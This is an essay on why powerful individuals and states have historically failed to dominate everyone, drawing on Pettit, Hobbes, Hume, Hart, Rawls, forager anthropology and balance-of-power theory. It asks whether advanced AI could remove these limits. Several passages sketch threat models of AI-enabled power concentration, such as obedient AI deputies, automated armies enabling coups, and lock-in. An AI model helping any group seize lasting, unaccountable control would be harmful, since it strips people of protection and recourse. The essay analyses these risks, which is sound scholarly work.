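# Historical limits on domination by powerful individuals and groups, and whether they hold under advanced AI

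## What domination means, and the argument that three conditions have limited it

Domination is a relation of power in which one person or group can interfere in the lives of others at will, and those others can neither prevent the interference nor hold anyone to account for it. Political philosophers apply the word to slavery, tyranny and the legal power that husbands once had over their wives. Historians and political scientists study the same relation on a larger scale, in conquests and empires. Powerful people have dominated others through most of recorded history, sometimes many millions at a time, but no person, family or state has gained lasting control over everyone.

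Three conditions may partly explain why domination has been limited: people are roughly equal in ability, property rights protect what each person holds, and the relative sizes of groups change slowly. The first and third rest on facts about human bodies, and property rights rest on institutions that humans staff. AI might upset all three conditions if it can do human work, its owners can copy it at will, and only a few people own it.

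### Domination without cruelty

The word "domination" comes from the Latin *dominus*, the master of a slave, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to shape its modern definition. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, first defines domination within a single choice. Another agent interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent dominates the person in that choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker talk at election time, so the worker speaks without interference but only with the employer's permission.

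Many such powers are trivial, so Pettit says that an agent dominates a *person*, and not just a choice, when its power extends to the basic liberties. These are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as those about speech, movement, association and contracts. By his test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

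The standard illustration is the kindly slaveholder, who leaves his slaves mostly alone. If freedom were only a matter of being left alone, a slave who learned to read his owner's moods and stay on his good side would become freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that many people find this hard to accept. A change in the law that limited what the owner may do to him would make the slave freer. American colonists made the same complaint in the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished, which made it, as Pettit put it in the magazine Persuasion, a "kindly boss".

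Inequality is different from domination. A surgeon may earn ten times what her neighbour the bus driver earns, but she does not dominate him if the law protects his house, job and person against her. There may also be domination without inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Andreas Schmidt's case of two perfectly matched gunslingers, each able to kill the other. Schmidt thinks they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that the complaint against slaveholders and tyrants was always about unequal standing, and the gunslingers have equal standing. This disagreement does not matter for the history of empires, because their rulers were all more powerful than their subjects.

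Influence is not domination either. A popular author may change how millions of people vote or raise their children, but readers can stop reading, and the author can do nothing to them if they do. The distinction is not always clear, because Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, and critics have asked whether this means that any persuasive person dominates the gullible. The best answer is probably that it is a matter of degree, and that the more easily readers can check a claim elsewhere, the less power the author has over them.

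Legitimate authority differs from domination because the people subject to it control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with at least a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob will interfere with her, but he is accountable to her for how he does it. A state can have the same relation to its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. Other philosophers, including Frank Lovett, require only that effective and commonly known rules constrain the power. On either account, a tax collector in a well-run democracy has authority over people without dominating them.

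Some philosophers think Pettit's definition makes domination too common. A nurse could always harm her patient, and it seems odd to class her with a tyrant, so Marilyn Friedman suggests counting only actual or attempted interference. But then a wife who escapes her husband's anger by constantly flattering him would count as free of domination, which seems worse. Pettit's wider definition is in any case better suited to studying limits on rulers, because a limit has to be something that would stop a bad-tempered ruler, not just the luck of having a good-tempered one.

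The concept of domination can become too broad in a second way. Keith Dowding points out that for any person there is always some coalition of others who could stop that person from acting. If that were enough for domination, everyone would dominate everyone. Pettit answers by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the mere possibility that such an agent might form. Students could in principle drive a professor out of the classroom, but no student expects the rest to join in, so they do not dominate the professor. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant is dominated, because the diners and staff already know they would back one another in throwing him out. The same distinction applies to forecasts about AI. The possibility that some company or government might one day be able to override everybody else is a reason for worry in proportion to its likelihood, but it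 is not yet domination.

### The argument in steps

The three conditions come from separate literatures: political philosophy and anthropology for equality of ability, political economy for property, demography and writing on the long-term future for population change and the death of rulers. Put together, they give an argument of this shape:

1. Nobody can dominate very many people for long without an advantage over them that is both large and lasting.
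2. Rough equality has kept advantages small. No person is so much more able than others that a modest number of them combined could not stop that person.
3. Property rights have kept advantages contained. Where others, including the state, respect people's claims to what they hold, the strong cannot simply take whatever would make them stronger.
4. Slow population change has kept advantages slow to build and temporary. A group's share of the workers, soldiers or voters usually shifts over generations, which gives rivals time to respond, and every ruler dies.
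5. Advanced AI may remove each of these conditions.
6. So lasting domination of very many people, perhaps of everyone, may become easier than before.

Premise 1 is partly a point about what domination involves and partly a generalisation from history. Premises 2 to 4 are historical claims, which can be true of some periods and false of others. Premise 2 goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, and the evidence for it is much older than the evidence for premise 3. Premise 5 is a forecast, and the conclusion can be no more certain than that forecast.

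Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the work humans do, including planning, research, administration and fighting, at lower cost. The systems of December 2026 cannot yet do this, though they have come some way towards it. The strongest models work as AI agents, which are running copies of a model that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have settled famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still direct and check much of this work, and armies, police forces and tax offices still depend on human staff.

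Several writers have made the forecast in premise 5, or something close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect that AI could concentrate power intensely, both within and between countries, and that automated armies could make coups more likely. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill writes that rulers who wanted to control the future have been frustrated because they died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and had their plans upset by rebels and foreign rivals. He thinks AI could weaken all of these obstacles and so make lock-in possible, after which far fewer long-run outcomes would remain likely. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give a more general reason for concern, which is that many of our moral practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need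 not hold for minds that people can mass-produce.

The step from 5 to 6 is weaker than it looks, because removing a limit makes domination easier only if no other limit does the same job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts the latter must explain why the available means of correction would fail. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think those means would mostly work. They compare today's forecasters to Karl Marx, who saw real tendencies in early industry, projected them forward and predicted crisis, but markets and elections spread wealth and power instead. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today.

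The precedent is good evidence against the claim that early leads always last. It is weaker evidence against premise 5, because the correction that Goldstein and Salib describe took place while employers still needed workers and governments still needed soldiers and taxpayers. This nineteenth-century precedent doesn't show whether the correction would happen without those needs.

### What the conditions did not prevent

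The three conditions were not enough to prevent domination. At most, they kept it smaller or shorter than it would otherwise have been. Slavery, conquest and long-lived empires all happened among people who were mortal, roughly equal in ability and slow to multiply. Many of the societies that practised them also had property law, and in the American South that law enforced slaveholders' ownership of people.

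Past empires have been limited in both size and duration. *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978) measured the largest states on historical maps from 3000 BC onwards. About 2,500 years ago, Persia became the first empire to control 2 million square miles. In the last 800 years, the Mongol, British and Russian empires each passed 8 million, out of some 57 million square miles of dry land on Earth. Few states have lasted a thousand years, and empires have tended to stay near their greatest extent for only a few centuries, or even a few years, before shrinking.

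Taagepera allowed for errors of about 10 per cent in these figures, and he chose area because he could measure it, while admitting that power is what matters. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) adds that he relied on research from the 1970s and earlier, and that later scholars found several large empires missing from his list. These problems don't change the main pattern, which is that nobody has come close to holding all the world's land.

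Within a single region, one state can conquer all the others. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares early modern Europe, where no state conquered the rest, with China between 656 and 221 BC. The Chinese states also fought, formed alliances and built up armies, but Qin eventually conquered them all. For the people who lived there, that was close to world domination. Qin's dynasty fell after about fifteen years, but the Han restored the unified empire. Hui concludes that domination of a whole system of states is no less possible than balance among them, and that theorists have mistaken Europe's experience for a general law.

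### Distance, slow news and unreliable deputies

The three conditions also have rivals. Perhaps nobody has ruled the world for reasons that have little to do with equality, property or population.

Distance is the simplest of these reasons. An army loses strength as it moves away from home because it must carry or seize its supplies, and the effect is worse across mountains, deserts and seas. Distance also delays news. Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938) gives the example of the Persian royal road. A rider could bring word from Sardis, near the Aegean, to the capital at Susa in a month, but an army needed three months to march back, so a governor who rebelled in Sardis had about four months before the king's army arrived. Armies still moved slowly two thousand years later. According to Seshat's *Social Complexity / Social Scale*, a Habsburg infantry regiment could expect to march for a month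 from Vienna to the Italian frontier.

A distant ruler must then rely on deputies, who have aims of their own. He can appoint inspectors to watch them, but somebody has to watch the inspectors, and the cost mounts. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, build a model of imperial decline on this burden. If *x* is an empire's territory as a share of its peak, and *t* is the number of years from the peak (negative before it), then

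*dx/dt = r x (1 − e^(αt))*

Here *r* is the rate at which the empire would expand with no burden, and α is the rate at which the burden grows. The term in brackets is positive while territory grows, zero at the peak, and increasingly negative afterwards. Roman and colleagues fit the curve to fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Napoleonic France. For Britain, the fit gives an α of about 7 per cent a year. As a check, they compare this with the Colonial Service, which grew from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts by 1954, or 5 to 7 per cent a year.

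The match is suggestive, but any positive α makes the curve turn down, so the equation builds in decline, and all fourteen empires had already declined. The burden in the model also grows with time rather than with the empire's size, which is odd if it represents the difficulty of administering territory. The model describes the shape of the fall well, but the empires could still have fallen because subjects rebelled or rivals combined against them.

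Taagepera's dates for the growth of empires are better evidence for the rival explanations. The largest empires grew suddenly around 600 BC, which he attributes to better ways of delegating power, and again around 1600 AD, which he attributes to faster communication. Neither change made people less equal in ability or quicker to multiply, so the three conditions alone don't easily explain why empires jumped in size at those times. The telegraph later removed most of the delay in sending news, yet no world ruler followed. This is limited evidence, though, because less than two centuries have passed and only a handful of powers have been in a position to try.

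Advanced AI may weaken these obstacles as well. Rulers already have fast communication, but they have lacked deputies who read every report and never pursue their own interests. AI agents might become such deputies, and a ruler could check whether a copy had drifted by comparing it with a stored original. The agents would have to reliably do what they are told, which developers could not yet guarantee in December 2026. If developers manage it, the argument's conclusion could come true even if historians decided that rough equality, property and slow population change had never mattered much.

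Eli Dourado, in *Why are there so few attempts at world domination?*, suggests that as the world's population and economy grew, the power needed to dominate it rose faster than the means of doing so. He offers this as a casual hypothesis, without data. If he is right, AI that made every country richer at a similar pace might not help a would-be ruler, while AI that made one country or company much richer than the rest would help.

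## Rough equality of ability in Hobbes, Hume, Hart and Rawls

Most of what philosophers say about rough equality goes back to four people. Thomas Hobbes, writing at the end of the English civil wars, used it to explain why people need a government. A century later David Hume asked what we would owe to creatures much weaker than ourselves. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls took up the idea in the twentieth century. Their arguments need some adapting to apply to domination, because none of them was mainly trying to explain why tyrants fail.

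### Hobbes: why equals fight, and why they want a ruler

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he argues that the differences are too small for anyone to claim a benefit that others could not claim as well. The weakest person can kill the strongest, he says, either by "secret machination" or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains equally in equal time. He adds, as a joke, that nearly everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom, which is the usual sign of a fair distribution.

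Hobbes makes one exception to rough equality, for science, by which he means reasoning from general rules. He says very few people have this skill, and only in a few subjects. The exception was easier to dismiss in 1651 than it is now, when armies depend on physics and engineering that most of their soldiers could not explain.

From equality, the argument proceeds like this:

1. People who are equal in ability have equal hopes of getting what they want.
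2. If two people want something that they cannot both have, they become enemies.
3. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house can expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. Whoever takes it is then in the same danger.
4. The safest course is to strike first, and to master other people until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Even those who would be content with little must do this, because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake and a purely defensive person would not last long against them.
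5. Without a common power over them all, people therefore live in a state of war. They may not be fighting on any given day, but everyone knows that they are willing to. Nobody can count on keeping what they make, so there is little farming, building or learning.
6. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life incline people towards peace, and reason suggests terms on which they could agree.

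In later chapters Hobbes argues that these terms require a sovereign whom everyone obeys.

In Hobbes's account, rough equality stops any single person from dominating the rest by strength or cunning, but it also makes people afraid of one another, and that fear leads them to try to dominate. Hobbes's remedy is a very powerful ruler, who does not have to be an exceptional person because his strength comes from the obedience of many others. Hobbes's argument therefore rules out domination through one person's own abilities, but not domination by whoever commands an organised group.

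The ability to kill is also less useful than Hobbes suggests. A slave may be able to poison his master, and that danger might make the master more careful. But the slave may still have no way out of slavery, because other masters and the courts would hunt him down if he killed his master.

Hobbes describes one case in which war between equals has no remedy. Kings have no power above them, so they face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. He thinks this causes less misery than war between individuals, since kings protect their own subjects' work.

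### Hume: creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume tries to show that the rules of justice, by which he mostly means respect for property, exist only because they are useful. He imagines situations in which they would have no use. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours. At the other extreme, the survivor of a shipwreck grabs whatever will keep him afloat, and a good man who has fallen among bandits picks up the nearest sword without asking who owns it. In ordinary life, which lies between these extremes, goods are scarce but not hopelessly so, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing. Philosophers now call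 such conditions the circumstances of justice.

Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no property rights against us. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions", he writes, and our kindness would be the only check on our will. He denies that this would be a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

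The creatures are in almost exactly the position of the kindly slaveholder's slaves. But Hume's condition is very demanding, since it requires that the creatures be incapable of *all* resistance. Slaves have run away, worked slowly, broken tools and rebelled, and Hume does not say how much resistance it takes before justice becomes useful. His example is an extreme case, and most weak groups have had some ability to resist.

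Hume then compares three real cases with his imaginary one, starting with animals, which he says are plainly in the position of the weak creatures. Next, he writes that the "great superiority" of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine themselves on the same footing towards them, and that they then threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". Hume takes European superiority for granted, but "tempted" and "imagine" suggest he thought the colonisers were mistaken, and by his own standard humanity should still have restrained them.

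Women are the third case. Hume says that many nations have reduced them to something like slavery and denied them property, and that men everywhere are strong enough to keep up this tyranny if they stay united. He believes women can usually break up the men's alliance by their "insinuation, address, and charms" and so share in all the rights of society. This is much too cheerful a picture of the eighteenth century. In England at the time, women could not vote, and a wife's money and goods became her husband's. But Hume did notice that the strong may hold back because they want the willing company of the weak rather than because they fear them, a motive that Hobbes's chapter leaves out.

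### Hart: a fact that might have been otherwise

Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) asks whether there is anything that every legal system must contain. In the ninth chapter, "Laws and Morals", Hart answers that any group of people who want to survive together will need some rules against violence, some form of property and some way of making promises binding. He derives these from five obvious facts: people are vulnerable to attack, approximately equal, only moderately generous, short of resources, and limited in foresight and self-control.

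Hart uses "approximate equality" to mean that nobody is so much more powerful than others that he could dominate them alone for more than a short time. He notes that "even the strongest must sleep". This equality is a contingent fact. Some people might have been immensely strong and hardly needed rest, and they would have had much to gain from aggression and little from compromise.

Approximate equality makes mutual restraint necessary, since no one can expect to win a free-for-all. It also makes restraint possible. Some people will always try to enjoy the protection of the rules while breaking them, so the law-abiding need a way to punish them. This works only because the law-abiding are, together, stronger than the law-breakers. If a few people were vastly stronger than everyone else, trying to punish them would be as dangerous as leaving them alone.

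In that case, Hart writes, the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Since resources are scarce, several strong men would emerge, each with a following. They would sometimes fight, and at other times the risk of losing might keep an uneasy peace. Hart's evidence is international relations, where states differ far more in strength than people do. States had long been unable to organise punishment of the strongest among them, and international law did not cover matters that those states considered vital. He wondered whether atomic weapons, once every state could get them, would make states more equal.

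In the unequal world Hart imagines, nobody rules everyone, because the strong stop each other from doing so. Even with large differences in ability, one of the strong would have to defeat or absorb the others to become the sole ruler.

Hart's definition rules out only one person dominating the rest *without co-operation*, and rulers have always had co-operation. Hart points out that a society has to offer protection to enough of its members to get their willing support, but not to all of them. The supporters can then hold down a subject group, which may be smaller or larger than their own, depending on how well each side is armed and organised. He gives slave societies, Nazi Germany and South Africa as examples. Courts and officials make this easier, because the power they concentrate can be used for "the oppression of numbers with whose support it can dispense".

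### Rawls: when questions of justice arise, and who is owed it

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), takes his account of the circumstances of justice largely from Hume and also cites Hart. The objective circumstances concern people's situation. Many people live in the same territory, with moderate scarcity. They are roughly similar in physical and mental powers, or at least none "can dominate the rest", and the united force of others can block anyone's plans. The subjective circumstances concern their aims and beliefs. People have different plans for their lives, make conflicting claims and have limited knowledge. Without these circumstances, there is no occasion for justice, just as there is no occasion for physical courage without danger.

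Rawls, however, does not think a fair division should reflect how much trouble each person could cause. He discusses Richard Braithwaite's example of two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who must divide their playing time. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke, a pianist, would rather neither played than both. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's bargaining theory gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls says that something has clearly gone wrong, and that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He instead asks which principles people would choose if they did not know how strong, clever or rich they were.

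Rawls leaves out physical and mental power when he asks who is owed justice. He holds that equal justice is owed to anyone who can form a conception of their own good and can have a sense of justice. Having more of either ability brings no extra basic rights. He compares this with the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it wherever they are.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) apply this part of Rawls to AI in *Artificial Persons*, drawing mainly on his later book *Political Liberalism*. They argue that neither ability requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They do not think current systems qualify. They also would not give artificial persons the same rights as humans, because the two would differ in what keeps them in existence and in why they would cooperate. The difference in why they would cooperate matters here because Hobbes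 and Hart both derive cooperation from the needs and fears that come with having a human body.

### Three claims about equality

These writers make three claims about rough equality that are easy to run together:

- The explanatory claim is that rules of justice arise among people because they are roughly equal.
- The motivational claim is that rough equality gives people a reason to keep the rules, since anyone they wrong may hit back.
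- The moral claim is that people owe justice only to those who are roughly their equals in power.

Hobbes and Hart mostly make the first two claims. Rawls accepts something like the explanatory claim and rejects the moral one. Hume is harder to place. At the start of *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he distinguishes how people came to establish the rules from why we think it morally good to follow them. But the *Enquiry* makes usefulness the sole source of both the rules and their merit, which is why he moves so quickly from saying that justice towards the weak creatures would be useless to saying that we would not owe it to them.

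An infant cannot hurt anyone who wrongs it, so fear of infants cannot explain the rules that protect them, but fear of their parents can explain some of those rules. I have a reason not to harm my neighbour's child because my neighbour is about as strong as I am. This gives the child no protection against its own parents, and Roman law did allow a father to abandon a newborn. The explanatory and motivational claims therefore fit the treatment of infants fairly well once we count protection through other people. The moral claim does badly because it implies that harming a foundling whom no adult cared about would not wrong the child. Rawls avoids this result by counting the *potential* for a sense of justice.

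Severely disabled people may also have relatives who would defend them, but some will never have the abilities that Rawls requires. He concedes that they "may present a difficulty" but does not resolve it. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor 2014) rejects the accounts in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because of whom they exclude. The motivational claim also does not fully explain why many countries give disabled people legal rights that they could never enforce by their own strength. Sympathy is part of the reason, and perhaps so is the knowledge that anyone might become disabled.

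The treatment of animals fits the explanatory claim better. Many animals are much stronger than a person, but they cannot combine against us or plan revenge, and people have mostly treated them as property. Laws against cruelty are closer to what Hume called "gentle usage" than to justice. Rawls thinks we owe animals compassion but probably not strict justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that almost everyone accepts that pigs are sentient, but that this does little to improve how pigs are treated.

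Conquered peoples are the hardest case for the view that rough equality gives much protection. Person for person, the peoples whom Europeans conquered were as able as the Europeans. But the invaders had better weapons and organisation, and in the Americas their diseases killed enormous numbers of people. Equality between individuals did not stop one group from taking everything from another. Conquest is also the best argument against the moral claim that people are owed justice only while they can resist. If that were true, a conqueror could reduce or end his obligations to people by taking away their power to resist.

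### What the weak are owed and what they will get

Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, reports that Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum make the related complaint that Hume cannot explain what is wrong with oppression. Barry's objection also applies to theories that treat justice as simply a mutually beneficial bargain. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* explains that a bargain can be stable and benefit both sides but still be unjust, because the weaker side accepted it only for lack of a better alternative. A starving man, for example, gains by working for nothing but his food. Barry concludes that justice requires impartiality between the parties, whatever their bargaining strength. The same reasoning might apply beyond human beings. Garner (2012), in *Much Ado About Nothing?*, thinks that defenders of animals would gain from a contract-based argument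 for animals' moral status, alongside the familiar arguments from rights and utility.

Some of Hume's readers think the critics have misread him. Hope's *The Circumstances of Justice* (2010) argues that Hume's account of when justice arises does not assume that justice is a matter of mutual advantage. Cruise argues that justice, for Hume, comes from conventions that solve shared problems in a way we would approve of from a general point of view, and that it covers promises and violence as well as property. They may be right about Hume's theory as a whole, but the passage on the weak creatures remains awkward. A wider reading of justice may even make it more awkward, because the creatures would then lack more than property rights.

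Barry and Nussbaum's objection concerns what the strong *owe* to the weak. It does not undermine rough equality as an explanation of what has limited domination, because that explanation concerns what the strong will do. Slaves were owed justice and did not get it, so Barry can be right about morality and Hume right about how people with unchecked power tend to behave.

This reply is correct, but people's beliefs about what others are owed also affect how they act. Hart lists several motives for obeying rules, including concern for others and respect for the rules themselves, and neither depends on others being able to retaliate. Many of the British campaigners against the slave trade had nothing to fear from slaves. Their success in 1807 is evidence that moral conviction can help people who are too weak to help themselves. This is limited reassurance, because English ships had by then been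 carrying slaves for more than two centuries. The campaigners also had power that the slaves lacked, since they could petition Parliament and publish freely, and some of them sat in the House of Commons.

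## Coalitions of the weak against the strong

The strongest man in a village may beat any other villager in a fight and still be unable to rule the village by his own strength, because he would have to be stronger than all the people who might combine against him. Hobbes relied on this when he wrote that the weakest could kill the strongest by joining with others. How much this protects the weak depends on how many of them it takes to overcome someone stronger, and on whether they actually combine.

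### The arithmetic of ganging up

Economists who model conflict often use a simple formula, the ratio contest function. If one side has strength *A* and the other has strength *B*, the first side wins with probability

*p = A / (A + B)*

Suppose that a band has 30 members, that one man is twice as strong as each of the others, and that each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the fighters' total strength. He has a 2/3 chance of beating a single rival, a 1/2 chance against two together, a 2/5 chance against three, and a 2/31 chance, or about 6 per cent, against all 29. He would need to be 29 times as strong as an ordinary member to have an even chance against the whole band, and 261 times as strong to have a 90 per cent chance, and no human being is close to either.

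These figures apply only if the others can agree on whom to fight, arm themselves, turn up at the same time and share the risk. If only one of the 29 turns up, the strong man is again more likely to win.

A common variant of the formula squares both strengths, which raises the stronger side's chance of winning. The strong man then beats one rival with probability 4/5, and three rivals together with probability 4/13, or 31 per cent. If he can fight the three one at a time, without tiring or getting hurt, his chance of beating them all rises to (4/5)³, or 51 per cent, so he gains by keeping them apart.

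He can also build a coalition of his own. If he wins over 14 of the other 29, his coalition has a strength of 16 against 15 and is more likely than not to beat everyone else.

### Foragers who dominate their leaders

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought that many hunter-gatherers acted together to stop strong individuals from dominating them. He called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", because the followers dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. In his view, some foragers want power as much as people do anywhere else, but the rest of the band will not let them have it. He writes that such an arrangement contains "potentially explosive political tension", in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*.

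The sanctions Boehm described start mildly. People gossip about a man who boasts or gives orders, and then criticise and ridicule him to his face. If that does not work, they may ignore him, or move away and camp without him. As a last resort, they may kill him.

His evidence came mostly from ethnographers' accounts of recent foragers. He built a database of 150 societies that he thought resembled those of the late Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, refer to 58 that he had coded by 2012, and they describe the killing of group members, including executions by the group, as rare but well documented. The threat of execution may still have been important, since people seldom have to carry out a threat that works. But the rarity of killings makes the theory harder to test, because a band with no would-be bullies would look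 much the same to a visitor as a band that frightens them into behaving.

### Why weapons helped the weak

*Zoon politikon* gives an evolutionary explanation for this pattern. A male chimpanzee gets to the top through his own fighting ability and his alliances. Chimpanzees make simple tools, but no non-human primate has been recorded injuring or killing one of its own species with a weapon, so a chimpanzee who wants to depose a stronger one has to get close enough to be bitten.

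Early humans could throw stones and spears. In terms of the contest function, weapons bring people's strengths closer together. A man twice as strong as his neighbour at wrestling may be hardly any more dangerous when both have spears, and he can be killed by a spear thrown by someone he never saw. Weapons also made it safer for a group to punish one of its members, since nobody had to grapple with him. Gintis and colleagues add that people who hunted large animals depended on one another for food, so they could not safely drive too many companions away. From these two changes, they conclude that physical dominance stopped working well and leaders had to rely on persuasion.

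The evidence for the weapons is better than the evidence for their political use. At Schöningen in Germany, archaeologists found well-balanced wooden throwing spears near more than a dozen butchered horses. Early humans could therefore kill large animals at a distance, and it would be surprising if they had never used such spears on each other. A painting in Spain's Remigia cave is closer to evidence of political use. It shows a group of archers standing near a man on the ground, with one arrow in him for each archer. The scene might be an execution, shared so that nobody alone bore the blame. But it might equally be a revenge raid, and it dates only from the early Neolithic, when people in some places were already farming.

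Weapons also help the strong man. If he is armed, he can injure or kill some of his attackers even if they outnumber him, so each of them has a reason to let somebody else go first.

### Unequal foragers, and the return of hierarchy

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, dispute the picture of small, mobile, egalitarian bands that this account relies on. They point out that Boehm left settled foragers out of his database, which would have excluded many counterexamples if those foragers were the most likely to have chiefs.

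They list settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions of the world. By my count of their entries, 17 of the 34 show marked inequality.

 They use "inequality" broadly, to cover large differences in wealth, fixed ranks and coercive authority, so not all 17 had rulers who dominated them.

The Calusa of southern Florida got nearly all their wealth from fishing and gathering, yet they had a hereditary king who ruled for life. When the Spanish described them in the mid-1500s, he collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages, in a domain larger than modern Switzerland, and supported full-time soldiers and priests. Other settled foragers kept slaves.

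Even mobile bands were not always equal. Singh and Glowacki report that older men often formed a coalition that dominated everyone else through ritual or political authority. The !Kung of southern Africa, often used as a model of early human equality, may also have had stronger leaders in the past. Two early accounts describe hereditary leadership among them, and outside headmen took control of their territory in the 1920s, before most of the well-known fieldwork.

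Some of the variation may come from how easily people can leave. If rich fishing grounds lie next to poor land, whoever controls the fishing can demand a great deal from the others before they would do better elsewhere. The threat of leaving then puts little pressure on whoever is in control, even though people are as equal in ability as before.

Stored wealth matters for a similar reason. Gintis and colleagues accept that hierarchy returned once people could accumulate property, because a rich man can pay allies and guards to protect him from those who would otherwise kill him. These paid supporters play the same role as the gang of 15 in the arithmetic above. But Gintis and colleagues add that farming at first produced great political inequality in only a few societies, and that states appeared only after a millennium of settled agriculture.

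Boehm's account therefore describes what some groups can do, but it is not a general law of early human life. People were equal in ability both in bands that mocked boasters and under the Calusa king.

### Guns among the Enga

New weapons can also upset an existing balance. The Enga of Papua New Guinea, a group of some 110 tribes, fought each other with bows and arrows until 1990. Their wars had some limits. Live Science's *Old Traditions Ease Tribes' Modern Warfare* reports that around 1850 Enga leaders set up a system in which people compensated their enemies for deaths with live pigs and other valuables. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner explained that war was partly a way to keep clans in balance so that they could go on exchanging goods.

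In 1990 the Enga took up shotguns and M-16 rifles. Wiessner and Pupu's *Toward peace* describes how youths of about 17 to 28 took charge of the wars between clans, and some fifteen years of devastation followed. The University of Utah's *How tribal courts can end war* (2012) reports 4,816 deaths between 1990 and 2010 and mentions mercenaries known as "Rambos".

A rifle can make an inexperienced youth as dangerous as a veteran, so in one sense the guns probably made individuals more equal. They did not make anyone safer, because the elders who knew how to end a war had lost control of the fighters. Guns may not have been the only cause, since Australian colonial rule, which began in the 1950s, had already ended many Enga traditions, including the great exchanges of pigs.

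The Enga recovered through institutions. People asked the elders to adapt the old customs to the new kind of war, and clan and church leaders made peace through state-approved village courts. Wiessner and Pupu found in records of 501 recent wars and 129 court sessions that both wars and war deaths fell sharply. The Enga took more than a decade to reach this new balance, and thousands of people died in the meantime.

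### States against a would-be hegemon

States face the same problem as the band of 30, but they are fewer and differ much more in strength. According to balance-of-power theory, when one state threatens to control the rest, the other leading states will arm themselves, copy its methods and form alliances until it can no longer do so. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed this had happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

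Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tested the theory on eight cases from elsewhere or from earlier times. They run from the Assyrian empire, around 900 BC, through Persia and the Greek cities, Rome, India and China, to the Americas before 1800 and East Asia before 1900. The book reports that the outcome in these cases was hegemony "over and over again". A reader's blog note, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), says the book found overall that balancing played a role only about half of the time.

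In this book, the editors define hegemony as effective control by one state over another's foreign policy, and they class a whole system as hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Both standards require much less than world domination. Rome qualifies although it never controlled the Parthians or the larger German tribes, and Ming China qualifies as the overlord of Korea and Vietnam, which had their own kings. The cases therefore show that coalitions often fail to stop one state from becoming supreme in its region, but they do not show how far such a state could go.

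Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons for these failures. Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so a distant state may leave the fighting to the conqueror's neighbours. The neighbours may submit on mild terms rather than risk destruction. Some states join the conqueror for a share of the spoils. States may also be unsure which of them is the real danger, and a coalition that brings down an old hegemon may clear the way for a new one.

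An ambitious state can make all of this worse by offering one rival a separate peace while it attacks another, and by bribing officials in the state it means to attack next. Conquest may then add to its strength. For example, three states with a strength of 1 each are together stronger than an empire with a strength of 2. If the empire absorbs one of them while the others do nothing, it has a strength of 3 against their combined 2. Qin outlasted the coalitions that the other Chinese states formed against it.

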